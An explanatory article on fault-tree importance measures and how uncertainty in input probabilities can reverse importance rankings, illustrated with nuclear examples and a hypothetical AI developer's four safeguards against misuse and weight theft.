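# How uncertain input probabilities change importance rankings in fault trees

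## What does an importance ranking measure, and where does uncertainty enter?

Fault tree analysis is a method for finding how a system can fail and how probable that failure is. An analyst starts from an unwanted outcome, such as a reactor losing its supply of cooling water, and traces it back through its possible causes until each cause is simple enough to be assigned a probability. An importance measure then gives each cause a number for how much it matters to the probability of the outcome, and sorting the causes by that number gives an importance ranking. Nuclear plants use these rankings to set maintenance priorities and to change testing or quality-assurance programmes. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model Elements* (Borgonovo, 2008), analysts usually calculate the ranking with every input at its base-case value.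 But they often know the inputs only to within a factor of ten or a hundred. Whether this uncertainty could change the ranking depends partly on how the measure combines the inputs.

### From a fault tree to a probability

The top event is the unwanted outcome at the top of the fault tree. A basic event is a failure at the bottom of the tree, which the analyst assigns a probability and does not break down further. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

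*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), illustrates both gates with a water supply that has one valve and two pumps side by side. Water stops reaching the reactor if the valve fails closed or both pumps fail to run. The tree therefore has an OR gate at the top, with the valve on one branch and an AND gate over the two pumps on the other.

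A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. The water supply has two minimal cut sets, failure of the valve alone and failure of both pumps together. Failure of the valve and one pump would also stop the water, but that combination is not minimal because the valve failure is enough. In bigger trees the same basic event appears on several branches, and the analyst has to multiply out the logic and remove the redundant terms. Vesely and colleagues do this for a tree whose top event needs "A or B or C" together with "C, or both A and B". It reduces to C, or both A and B, which has the same structure as the water supply. The work grows quickly with the size of the tree. They mention one with 299 basic events and 324 gates that has more than 64 million cut sets.

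If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its events. Adding the cut-set probabilities gives the rare-event approximation of the top-event probability, or total risk. The sum double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur together, but this error is negligible when all the probabilities are small.

A fault tree covers only the top event the analyst chose and the faults the analyst judged credible, so a failure left out of the tree has no importance rank.

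### The four-safeguard example

A hypothetical developer has an AI model that could help someone do serious harm. This could happen in two ways. First, a user could ask the model for help. Refusal training teaches the model to decline such requests, and a separate program, the output classifier, screens its answers. Harm follows if the training fails (R) and the classifier misses the request (C). Second, a thief could steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and run it without safeguards. Harm follows if the defences against weight theft fail (W) and the theft goes unnoticed (M).

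The tree has an OR gate at the top and an AND gate on each branch, so the minimal cut sets are {R, C} and {W, M}. Let the median probabilities, over some fixed period, be 0.01 for R, 0.002 for C, 0.0002 for W and 0.005 for M, and let the four failures be independent. Then

- R × C = 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.00002
- W × M = 0.0002 × 0.005 = 0.000001
- total risk = 0.000021, or about one in 48,000.

The route through the model's ordinary use carries twenty times the risk of the route through theft.

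### Four importance measures

All four common measures follow from one formula, given in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014). If a basic event has probability p, total risk is a·p + b, where a·p is the contribution from cut sets that contain the event and b is the contribution from the rest. For R, a is 0.002 (the probability of C) and b is 0.000001 (the theft route).

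Birnbaum importance is the top-event probability if the basic event has happened, minus that probability if it has not, which is (a + b) − b = a. The higher it is, the less protection remains once the safeguard in question has failed. It does not depend on the event's own probability p, so a safeguard that almost never fails can have a high Birnbaum importance.

Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is the share of total risk that comes from cut sets containing the basic event, or a·p / (a·p + b). Analysts compute it to find where the current risk comes from.

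Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the factor by which total risk would grow if the basic event were certain to happen, meaning the safeguard was gone: (a + b) / (a·p + b). Risk reduction worth (RRW) is the factor by which total risk would shrink if the basic event could not happen, meaning the safeguard was perfect: (a·p + b) / b. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) recommended RRW for deciding which features to improve, and RAW for deciding which most need maintenance and reliability checks to keep them from getting worse.

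The NRC's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties* lecture slides and some computer programs define RAW and RRW as differences and call the ratios "risk increase ratio" and "risk reduction ratio". Anyone comparing published values therefore has to check which definition each source uses.

For the four safeguards the values are:

| Basic event | Probability | Birnbaum | FV | RAW | RRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
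| R (refusal training fails) | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.95 | 95 | 21 |
| C (classifier misses the request) | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 476 | 21 |
| W (theft defences fail) | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 239 | 1.05 |
| M (theft goes unnoticed) | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.05 |

The four measures yield only two orders. RRW equals 1 / (1 − FV), so FV and RRW always rank basic events the same way. RAW can be rewritten as 1 + a(1 − p) / total risk, and since 1 − p is close to 1 for any rare failure, RAW nearly always gives the same order as Birnbaum. R and C tie for the highest FV, at 0.95, and W and M tie for the lowest, at 0.05. The events in each pair tie because they appear in only one cut set, which they share. The Birnbaum order is C, W, R, M.

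W and R have changed places because FV multiplies Birnbaum importance by the event's own probability, p, and divides the result by total risk. If the theft defences (W) fail, only detection can still prevent the harm, and it fails five times in a thousand. Refusal training (R) is backed up by a classifier that fails only twice in a thousand. Losing the theft defences is therefore worse, but they fail fifty times less often than refusal training, so they account for a smaller share of present risk.

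Both rankings are correct, but they suit different decisions. A manager with money for one improvement should look at FV or RRW, because a perfect classifier would cut total risk by a factor of 21, while perfect theft defences would cut it by about 5%. A manager deciding which safeguard must never be off, even for an afternoon, should look at RAW, which ranks W well ahead of R. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the NRC's outside advisers, called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary" for this reason. The committee was also uneasy about cut-offs. One scheme then in use counted a component as highly significant if its FV exceeded 0.005 and its RAW exceeded 2, if FV alone exceeded 0.1, or if RAW alone exceeded 100. Nobody knew how such limits related to the frequency of reactor accidents.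 Under that scheme, all four safeguards in the example, including M, would count as highly significant.

Two importance measures can rank the same components in exactly opposite orders. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (Hellmich, 2018) gives an example using a system that works when at least two of its three components work. With component reliabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, Birnbaum importance reverses the ranking given by a measure based on the covariance between component failure and system failure.

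FV and RAW both divide by total risk, so a basic event's value can change even when the event itself has not. Laitonen and Niemelä start with a single pump line in which pipe failure has an FV of about 0.001, then add a second pump and valve in parallel. System failure probability drops from about 0.01 to 0.00002, and the pipe's FV rises to 0.47. The pipe is as reliable as before and its Birnbaum importance is still 1, but it now accounts for a larger share of a much smaller total.

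### Two kinds of uncertainty

Every probability so far has been a fixed number, so none of this disagreement comes from uncertainty about the inputs. *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024), a paper on computing with imprecise inputs, describes fixed probabilities as the conventional assumption but an unrealistic one, because analysts face two kinds of uncertainty.

Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness of the event itself. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true value of a probability, which more knowledge could reduce. In the NRC slides' relief valve example, uncertainty about how many times the valve will operate before it fails is aleatory, and uncertainty about its true failure rate is epistemic. In the four-safeguard example, a developer who knew that M had a probability of 0.005 still could not say whether the next theft would go unnoticed. Uncertainty about whether that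 probability is 0.0005 or 0.05 is epistemic, and a series of staged thefts would help reduce it.

The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the question. Whether a weld cracks depends on the local metal, which looks random to someone picking any weld in the plant but knowable to someone inspecting a specific one. The distinction is still useful for importance rankings because a ranking from fixed probabilities already includes aleatory uncertainty, which the probabilities express, but leaves out epistemic uncertainty.

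The uncertainty in input probabilities varies widely from one input to the next. The NRC slides give industry-wide figures of 3 failures in 713 trials for explosive valves and 214 failures in 75,452 trials for emergency diesel generators. Dividing failures by trials gives probabilities of 0.0042 and 0.0028, but these don't show that the valve estimate is much less certain. A conventional 90% interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.011 for the valves and from about 0.0025 to 0.0032 for the generators. The valves' interval contains the generators' interval, so the data are not enough to tell which of the two fails more often.

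The slides also list two kinds of epistemic uncertainty that no distribution over R, C, W or M can express. The model may have the wrong form, or it may be incomplete, as it would be if the tree left out a third route to harm.

### The lognormal distribution and the error factor

Risk analysts usually describe epistemic uncertainty about a small probability with a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the probability is normally distributed. Britton, Al Hassan and Ring explain in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that this distribution suits failure rates because it allows only positive values and has a long right tail. It also matches the way people talk about rare failures, in factors rather than plus or minus a fixed amount.

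Its spread is the error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. Dividing the median by the error factor gives the 5th percentile. If R has a median of 0.01 and an error factor of 10, the analyst is 90% confident that the true value lies between 0.001 and 0.1. To draw random values from the distribution a computer needs sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm:

sigma = ln(error factor) / 1.645

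The constant 1.645 is the number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution to its 95th percentile. Error factors of 3, 10 and 100 correspond to sigmas of about 0.67, 1.40 and 2.80. The mean of a lognormal lies above its median, and the gap widens as the error factor grows, so it matters which one is used as the single representative value.

A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so it can produce values above 1, which are impossible for a probability. If R had a median of 0.01 and an error factor of 100, one draw in twenty would exceed 1, and the analyst would have to cap the distribution or choose another. Stated error factors also tend to be too small. Britton and colleagues report that when experts give a 5th and a 95th percentile, the values are likely to be nearer the 25th and 75th. If an expert's "within a factor of 3" covers only the range from the 25th to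 the 75th percentile, the corresponding error factor is about 15.

### What counts as a rank reversal

A point-estimate ranking fixes every probability at one value. A rank reversal occurs when two basic events change order under the same importance measure because other plausible probabilities replace the fixed ones. The swap of W and R between FV and Birnbaum is not a rank reversal, because the measure changes and the probabilities do not. The two measures quantify different things, so more data would not remove the swap.

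Uncertainty about M can change the ranking of W and C. Suppose M has a median probability of 0.005 and an error factor of 10, which puts its 95th percentile at 0.05. The Birnbaum importance of W equals the probability of M, so it rises from 0.005 at the median to 0.05 at the 95th percentile. The importance of C stays at 0.01, so W overtakes it. The developer could not have learned this by studying the theft defences, because the probability of W does not affect its own Birnbaum importance.

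Analysts often confuse how uncertain an importance value is with how much one input's uncertainty adds to the uncertainty of the total. In the same case, the tenfold rise in M multiplies the importance of W by ten but lifts total risk only from 21 to 30 in a million, while a tenfold rise in R would lift it to 201 in a million. Smith, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8*, the manual for the NRC's risk software, describe a basic event with a RAW point estimate of 4.3 and a 90% range from 2.5 to 6.8, whose uncertainty may still add little to that of the total. Someone who wants a sharper estimate of total risk should use a measure of each input's contribution to the total's uncertainty, such as the one Narukawa, Guichard and Takata propose in *Uncertainty Importance Evaluation in Probabilistic Risk Assessment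 Using Wasserstein Distance*. In the four-safeguard example, with equal error factors for all inputs, that person would collect data on R and C but not M, and the Birnbaum rank of W would remain as uncertain as before.

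## Why do rankings reverse when probabilities are uncertain?

Ranking two basic events by an importance measure usually means comparing two products of probabilities. A small error in the estimates can reverse the order when the products are close, but the order can survive large errors when they are far apart. The chance of a reversal also depends on which probabilities go into each product, how uncertain they are, and whether the same error affects both products.

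### Which probabilities each measure uses

Intuitively, a component's importance should depend on its place in the system and on its own reliability. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, adds that it should perhaps also depend on the uncertainty in the reliability estimate. None of the four common measures includes that uncertainty, and only some include the component's own reliability.

With total risk written as a·p + b, where p is the event's own probability, Birnbaum ranks events by a and FV ranks them by a·p. FV also divides by total risk, but that is the same for every event in the tree and has no effect on the order. In the four-safeguard example this gives:

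| Basic event | Birnbaum ranks it by | FV ranks it by |
|---|---|---|
| R (refusal training fails) | C | R × C |
| C (classifier misses the request) | R | R × C |
| W (theft defences fail) | M | W × M |
| M (theft goes unnoticed) | W | W × M |

Whether C outranks W on Birnbaum importance depends only on the probabilities of R and M, but on Fussell-Vesely (FV) importance it depends on the probabilities of all four events. Each side of an FV comparison has one more uncertain factor than in a Birnbaum comparison, so FV rankings tend to be less stable when the gap between the two sides is the same.

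There are exceptions, and the structure of the tree determines where they occur. No amount of uncertainty can break the FV tie between R and C, because both always have the numerator R × C. Their Birnbaum order can change, however. C ranks above R because refusal training is more likely to fail than the classifier (0.01 against 0.002). If the classifier turned out to be the weaker of the two, R would move above C. Borgonovo and Smith, in *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, give the general rule for components in parallel, where the system fails only if all of them fail. The RAW of each component is then 1 divided by its own failure probability, so the most reliable component ranks first. (Their text has the most unreliable component first, but this contradicts their formula.)

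The opposite happens at an OR gate. Suppose the developer splits W into two causes, an outside attack with probability 0.00015 and an insider theft with probability 0.00005. Either one defeats the theft defences and leaves only detection to prevent the harm, so both have the same RAW, 239. Borgonovo (2008) points out that such ties come from the logic of the tree, so no change in the probabilities removes them, and he observed this in a reactor model. FV differs between the two causes, at 0.036 for the outside attack and 0.012 for the insider theft. This order depends only on their own probabilities because M multiplies both.

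Uncertainty in an event's importance value does not reliably indicate uncertainty in its rank. Laitonen and Niemelä describe RAW as almost independent of the event's own probability, which is true of events that contribute little to total risk. But R contributes 95% of total risk, so if its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.1, total risk grows almost tenfold. Because total risk is the denominator of RAW, the RAW of R falls from 95 to 10 and the RAW of W falls from 239 to 26, but W still ranks above R.

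FV values can also mislead about how well each probability is known. A tenfold error in either direction puts the FV of W between 0.005 and 0.33, and the FV of R between 0.67 and 0.995. The smaller relative change makes R look much better known than W, but it occurs only because FV is a share of risk and cannot exceed 1. Either error changes the ratio of R × C to W × M, which determines the ranking, by the same factor of ten.

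An event's own probability does not enter its Birnbaum value, but it can affect the event's Birnbaum rank because it enters the values of other events. Hellmich notes that the Birnbaum order depends in general on the probabilities of all the components. He gives the example of a system that works when at least two of its three components work. The Birnbaum importance of each component is the probability that exactly one of the other two works. With reliabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the values are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.26, so the least reliable component ranks first. With reliabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, they are 0.26, 0.34 and 0.38, so the most reliable ranks first. (Hellmich's table lists both orders the other way round, but these values follow from his formula.) An analyst who knew which component was the most reliable could still get the importance ranking backwards by misjudging how reliable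 all three were.

### The probability of a reversal

The pairwise probability is the probability, over the epistemic uncertainty, that one basic event is more important than another. Borgonovo (2008) proposed calculating it for every pair of events and listing the results alongside the point-estimate ranking. If the value for the higher-ranked event in a pair is close to 1, the order is unlikely to reverse. At 0.5, either order is equally likely, and below 0.5, the reverse order is more likely.

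For lognormal inputs, the pairwise probability has a simple formula if each side of the comparison is a single product. Let X and Y be these products, such as R × C and W × M.

1. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Each of these is normally distributed, and with independent inputs their sum is too. So ln X − ln Y has a normal distribution.
2. The mean of that distribution is ln k, where k is the median of X divided by the median of Y.
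3. Its variance, s², is the sum of the sigma² of all the inputs, if they are independent. An input that appears in both products cancels, and the analyst leaves it out.
4. X is larger than Y when ln X − ln Y is above zero. The probability of this is

pairwise probability = Φ(ln k / s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

For example, with an error factor of 10, each input has a sigma of 1.40. Comparing R × C with W × M involves four inputs, so s is the square root of 4 × 1.40², or 2.80. The medians differ by a factor of 20, and ln 20 is 3.00, so the probability that R and C rank above W and M on FV is Φ(3.00/2.80) = Φ(1.07), or 86%. This leaves about a one in seven chance that the order is wrong.

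The table gives results for three comparisons when all the inputs are independent and have the same error factor. For the Birnbaum comparisons, s has only two inputs. Comparing C with W means comparing R with M (0.01 against 0.005), and comparing C with M means comparing R with W (0.01 against 0.0002).

| Error factor | R and C above W and M on FV (k = 20) | C above W on Birnbaum (k = 2) | C above M on Birnbaum (k = 50) |
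|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

The FV order of the two routes is more stable here than the Birnbaum order of C and W. FV uses twice as many uncertain inputs, but the gap of 20 more than makes up for the extra uncertainty. Even at an error factor of 3, the order of C and W has nearly a one in four chance of being wrong. The full Birnbaum order (C, W, R, M) can be right no more often than the order of its least certain pair, so at an error factor of 10 it is right at most 64% of the time.

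None of the values is below 0.5. As the error factor grows, ln k / s approaches zero and the pairwise probability approaches 0.5 from above. With lognormal inputs and a ranking based on medians, the higher-ranked event is therefore always more likely than not to be the more important one.

The formula also shows how far apart two medians must be for the order to hold with 95% probability. If m independent inputs enter the comparison, all with the same error factor, k must be at least

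(error factor)^√m

For two events compared by Birnbaum importance, each in its own two-event cut set, m is 2. Their medians must differ by a factor of about 5 when the error factor is 3, and by a factor of 26 when it is 10. For FV, m is 4, so the required factor is the square of the error factor, which is 9 for an error factor of 3 and 100 for an error factor of 10. In the example, the medians differ by a factor of 20, which is enough at an error factor of 3 but not at 10.

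These results depend on the accuracy of the error factors. If experts are as overconfident as Britton and colleagues warned, a stated error factor of 3 could correspond to a true one of about 15. The probability that R and C rank above W and M on FV would then be 0.82 instead of 0.99.

Inputs rarely all have the same error factor, and the most uncertain one can dominate s. Suppose R, C and W have error factors of 3, but nobody has tested detection, so M has an error factor of 100. The probability that R and C rank above W and M on FV is then 0.84, down from 0.99. M accounts for 85% of the variance. If staged thefts reduced its error factor to 10, the probability would rise to 0.95. Better data on only the other three safeguards would raise it very little from 0.84.

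Capping draws above 1 at exactly 1 hardly affects the table. With an error factor of 30, about 1.3% of the draws for R need capping, and with an error factor of 100, about 9% of all draws of the four inputs contain at least one value above 1. The Birnbaum comparison here is between two single probabilities, so capping cannot reverse their order, though it produces a tie if both exceed 1. For the FV comparison, capping changes the 0.70 by less than 0.01. Capping can have a much larger effect on the average risk, because the highest draws contribute most to an average.

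In most real fault trees, an event appears in many cut sets, so its importance is a sum of products. A sum of lognormal variables is not lognormal, so the formula becomes an approximation. Analysts then estimate the probability that one event outranks another by sampling all the inputs many times and counting how often it does. When events are ranked by FV, cut sets that contain both events add the same amount to each event's importance, so they don't affect the order. If an event appears in several cut sets of similar size whose uncertainties are independent, the errors partly offset each other, and its importance is less uncertain than any one of those cut sets would suggest.

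### Longer cut sets

Each extra event in a cut set multiplies the set's probability by another uncertain number. If n independent inputs each have an error factor of 10, their product has an error factor of 10^√n, which is 26 for two inputs, 54 for three and 100 for four. A developer who adds safeguards to a route therefore lowers the probability of harm by that route but increases the relative uncertainty in that probability.

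The order of two routes becomes less stable as a result. If two cut sets have n events each and share none, s is sigma × √(2n). With an error factor of 10 and medians that differ by a factor of 20, the probability that the FV order is right is:

- 0.93 for two single-event cut sets
- 0.86 for two cut sets of two events
- 0.81 for two cut sets of three events
- 0.78 for two cut sets of four events.

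The Birnbaum importance of an event in an n-event cut set is the product of the other n − 1 probabilities. Leaving out the event's own probability makes s about 29% smaller for Birnbaum than for FV with two-event cut sets, but only 13% smaller with four-event cut sets. Birnbaum's advantage in stability therefore shrinks as cut sets get longer.

The extreme case is a single-event cut set, whose event causes the top event without any other failure, so no other safeguard's probability enters the calculation. Borgonovo and Smith show that all such single points of failure have the same RAW, which is 1 divided by total risk. No event can have a higher RAW, because none can raise the top-event probability above 1. Uncertainty about probabilities therefore cannot remove a single point of failure from the top of a RAW ranking. It can still greatly change the event's FV ranking, because FV depends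 on how often the failure happens.

### Shared uncertainty

So far each input's error has been independent of the others. In practice, one mistake often affects several inputs. Two pumps of the same model have the same unknown failure rate, so an estimate that is too low for one is too low for the other. Borgonovo (2008) treats identical components as completely dependent in this sense, citing *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (Apostolakis and Kaplan, 1981). His model had 44 basic events but only 31 parameters, because identical components shared parameters.

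Nuclear analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. According to the NRC's 2017 guidance on uncertainty, it matters whenever analysts use the same data to estimate the probabilities of two or more basic events. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from a US power industry research institute, explains how to handle it in a simulation. In each trial, the computer draws one failure rate and uses it for all the similar pumps. Drawing a separate value for each pump would treat their failure rates as unrelated.

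Shared uncertainty is different from dependence between failures. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two and reports that analysts generally assume uncertainties about probabilities are independent, although this assumption can strongly affect the result. In the four-safeguard example, the failures would be dependent if a thief skilled enough to get past the defences were also more likely to escape notice. The uncertainty would be shared if the developer had estimated W and M from the same staged thefts, carried out by people less skilled than real thieves.

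Dependence between failures changes the probability of the cut set itself. The formula that Miralles-Dolz and colleagues use for two correlated events is

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + r × √[P(A)(1 − P(A))P(B)(1 − P(B))]

where r is the correlation between the events. With r = 0.02 for W and M, the probability of the theft route rises from 0.000001 to about 0.000021. That is just above the 0.00002 for the other route, so if R and C remain independent, the FV ranking reverses. This correlation is far too small for a few staged thefts to detect. An analyst should therefore check whether the failures are really independent before refining the error factors. The rest of this section assumes that they are, and that only the uncertainty about their probabilities is shared.

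#### When shared uncertainty cancels

If the developer has underestimated all four probabilities by a factor of three, R × C and W × M are both nine times too low. Their order is still correct because the error changes both products by the same factor.

In general, let one cut set have m uncertain events and the other n, with no events in common. Give all the inputs the same sigma, and let rho be the correlation between the logarithms of any two of them. Then

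s² = sigma² × [(1 − rho)(m + n) + rho(m − n)²]

If the cut sets are equally long, m − n is zero and the last term disappears. Shared uncertainty then multiplies s by √(1 − rho), which makes the ranking more stable. In the four-safeguard example with an error factor of 10, a correlation of 0.5 raises the probability that R and C rank above W and M on FV from 0.86 to 0.93. The probability that C ranks above W on Birnbaum rises less, from 0.64 to 0.69. A panel of experts who were all too optimistic about AI safeguards to the same degree could therefore still rank the safeguards correctly.

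If the cut sets differ in length, part of the shared error does not cancel when they are compared. Suppose one route to harm needs three failures, each with a median probability of 0.1, and another needs only one, with a median of 0.002. The three-event route has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001, so the single event ranks higher on FV. If all four true probabilities are twice the estimates, the three-event route has a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008 and the single event 0.004. The order reverses, even though every estimate was off by the same proportion, because the doubling applies three times to the first route and only once to the second. If the uncertainty is completely shared and the error factor is 3, the chance of a reversal is about 30%.

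When one cut set has three events and the other has one, (m + n) and (m − n)² both equal 4, so s is 2 × sigma whatever the correlation, and shared uncertainty does not affect the stability of the order. When one has four events and the other has one, shared uncertainty makes the order less stable, because (m − n)² is 9 and m + n is 5.

Shared uncertainty also makes the order less stable if it links only the events within each cut set. A developer might have one team estimate R and C and another estimate W and M. If the first team is too optimistic, it underestimates both R and C, and no matching error in W × M offsets this. When each of the two cut sets contains two events, this multiplies s by √(1 + rho).

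The table compares these cases for an error factor of 10 and medians that differ by a factor of 20.

| Cut sets compared on FV | rho = 0 | rho = 0.5 | rho = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two events against two, all inputs correlated | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Two against two, correlated only within each cut set | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Three against one, all inputs correlated | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Four against one, all inputs correlated | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

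Full cancellation also requires equal error factors. C ranks above W on Birnbaum importance because R's median probability is twice M's. Suppose R has an error factor of 10, M has an error factor of 3, and their uncertainty is completely shared. If both true values lie one standard deviation below their medians, R is below its median by a factor of 4.1, but M by a factor of only 1.9. R is then slightly less probable than M, so W ranks above C.

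#### The effect on average risk

Shared uncertainty affects rankings based on mean risk in another way. When two components in the same cut set have the same unknown failure probability, the cut set's probability is the square of that probability. The average of a square is greater than the square of the average, so multiplying the two means underestimates the cut set's mean probability. For a lognormal distribution, the true mean is higher by a factor of exp(sigma²), which is 1.6 for an error factor of 3 and 7.1 for an error factor of 10. According to the NRC guidance, ignoring shared uncertainty underestimates both the mean risk and the uncertainty around it.

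The effect on total risk is often small. EPRI reports an increase of less than 10% in several plant models. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, gives two reasons. Many different cut sets contribute to the total, and plants increasingly use their own data, which leaves fewer components relying on the same source. EPRI also calculated how much of the total risk must come from cut sets with correlated events before the total changes by 10%:

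| Error factor | Two correlated events per cut set | Three correlated events per cut set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 18% | about 3% |
| 5 | about 8% | about 1% |
| 10 | about 2% | much less than 1% |

The ranking can change a lot even when total risk changes little. Suppose a cut set of two identical valves with an error factor of 10 appears to contribute 1% of total risk. Correcting for shared uncertainty multiplies its mean by 7.1. Total risk rises by only 6%, but the valves' share rises from 1% to nearly 7%, which could move them past many other components. EPRI identifies simultaneous valve ruptures as a case where the effect can be significant.

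An analyst who calculates importance only from fixed values will miss this change. EPRI noted in 2008 that risk software generally calculated importance measures that way, and Choi's list of results that analysts still needed to produce included importance measures that account for shared uncertainty. Large models produce so many cut sets that analysts discard those below a chosen frequency before ranking basic events. The NRC guidance warns that they may discard some wrongly if they ignore shared uncertainty at that stage. A basic event that appears only in discarded cut sets will be missing from the ranking.

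## Which single number should stand for an uncertain probability?

To get one ranking without simulating thousands, an analyst has to choose one value for each uncertain probability. The usual choices are the median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and the mean, which is the distribution's average. The gap between a lognormal's median and mean grows with the error factor, so two basic events with different error factors can swap ranks when the analyst switches from medians to means, even with no new information about either event.

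### The narrow-and-wide pair

Let X and Y be two basic events, each of which causes the top event without any other failure. X is well studied, with a median probability of 0.01 and an error factor of 3. Y has hardly been studied, and has a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 100. The mean of a lognormal distribution is

mean = median × exp(sigma² / 2)

which is 1.25 times the median for X and 50 times the median for Y.

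| Basic event | Median | Error factor | Mean | Mean with draws above 1 capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.01 | 3 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Y | 0.001 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.025 |

X ranks first on FV at the medians, by a factor of ten, but Y ranks first at the means, by a factor of four, or two if the analyst caps impossible values. By the pairwise probability formula, X has the larger value in 79% of draws. X is therefore probably the more important event, but Y is more important on average because it can exceed X by a very large factor in the other 21%. About three quarters of Y's capped mean comes from the 5% of draws above 0.1.

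When X and Y are ranked by their means, the order depends on how wide the analyst thinks Y's distribution is. Y overtakes X only if Y's error factor is above about 46 (with capping). An analyst who judged the error factor to be 30 would put Y's mean at 0.008 and rank X first. Few experts could say whether their uncertainty was a factor of 30 or 100.

Switching from medians to means can also change the rankings in the four-safeguard example. If M (theft goes unnoticed) has an error factor of 100 and the other three inputs have an error factor of 3, C has a higher Birnbaum importance than W at the medians, because R has a probability of 0.01 and M only 0.005. At the means, R is 0.0125 and M is 0.075 if the analyst caps M's draws at 1, so W's Birnbaum importance is six times C's. The FV order of the two routes depends on this capping, although only 3% of M's draws are above 1. The mean of R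 × C is 0.000031, while the mean of W × M is 0.000019 with capping and 0.000063 without it.

### The case for the mean

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, used the failure of nuclear plants to argue that a decision-maker without further information should use the mean of an uncertain probability's distribution. He explicitly rejected the median, which others had suggested. He treated the uncertain probability as a "definitive number", meaning the number a person would adopt as the probability if they knew it. The probability of a single occurrence must then be the mean of that number's distribution. For instance, if a safeguard's failure probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.001, the chance that it fails next time is half of 0.1 plus half of 0.001, or 0.0505.

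His result covers a single occurrence. He found that when repeated trials share the same unknown probability, the chance of a given number of occurrences in n trials depends on the first n moments of the distribution (the averages of the probability, its square, its cube and so on). This can reverse the order of X and Y again. Y is twice as likely as X to happen in one period, but over 100 periods the chance of at least one occurrence is 63% for X and 28% for Y. Y still has the higher expected number of occurrences, 2.5 against 1.25, but they are concentrated in the few cases where its probability is high.

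A manager who counts every accident equally should therefore worry more about Y, but if the first accident would end the programme, X is the bigger threat over 100 periods. The analyst has to first choose the time span, then convert each draw into a probability for that span, and then average the results.

### Calculating the whole tree at the means

Using the mean for each input would be little help if the total risk calculated from those means were not itself the mean total risk. Borgonovo and Smith worked out when it is. In the four-safeguard example, the exact total risk is

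total risk = R × C + W × M − R × C × W × M

No probability appears twice in the same product, so total risk is a straight-line function of each probability when the others stay fixed. This is true of every fault tree with independent failures, because an event that occurs in two overlapping cut sets counts only once. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, and the average of a product is the product of the averages if the factors are independent. The expected total risk is then equal to the total risk at the mean probabilities. Borgonovo and Smith give three conditions for this:

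- **Separability.** Each probability depends on its own parameter, which no other probability uses.
- **Independence.** The uncertainty about one parameter is unrelated to the uncertainty about the others.
- **Nominal values equal to means.** The fixed value the analyst uses for each event is the mean of its probability.

The shape of the distributions does not matter. If all four safeguards have an error factor of 10, each mean is 2.7 times its median, and the expected total risk is about one in 6,700, compared with one in 48,000 at the medians. The ranking stays the same here because both cut sets have two events and the same error factors.

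The third condition is easy to break by accident. Analysts often calculate a failure probability from a failure rate, as 1 − exp(−rate × time), and put the uncertainty on the rate. Borgonovo and Smith give an example with three components in parallel and a nominal system failure probability of 0.036. When they set the mean of each failure rate equal to its nominal value, the expected failure probability was 0.012. Failure probability rises more slowly at higher rates, so rates above the mean raise the average probability less than rates below the mean lower it. The difference is small when failures are rare at every plausible rate, but a wide distribution can include rates high enough that failures are no longer rare.

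Borgonovo and Smith also extended RAW to include epistemic uncertainty. Their measure, epistemic risk achievement worth (ERAW), is

ERAW = expected total risk given that the event has happened / expected total risk

ERAW equals RAW calculated at the mean probabilities if the three conditions hold both before and after the analyst learns that the event has happened. The two measures agreed, apart from rounding, when Borgonovo and Smith assumed independence in a model of NASA lunar missions. X and Y tie on ERAW, as single points of failure do on RAW.

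### Ranking by expected risk removed

Total risk is linear in an event's probability p, so it can be written as a·p + b. Eliminating the event removes a·p and leaves b, which makes RRW at the means simple to interpret.

1. Neither a nor b contains p. With independent inputs, the expected values of a, b and the total are therefore the values calculated at the means.
2. RRW at the means is the expected total risk divided by the expected value of b.
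3. The expected total is the same for every event, so the event with the highest RRW has the lowest expected b. Eliminating it removes the most expected risk.

Ranking by RRW at the mean probabilities therefore orders events by how much eliminating each one would reduce expected risk, however wide the uncertainty. Eliminating Y removes about 0.025 of expected risk, and eliminating X removes about 0.012. The order is the same if the manager can only halve each probability, because halving removes half as much risk as elimination. The ranking does not account for the cost of each improvement or show whether a study of Y should come first.

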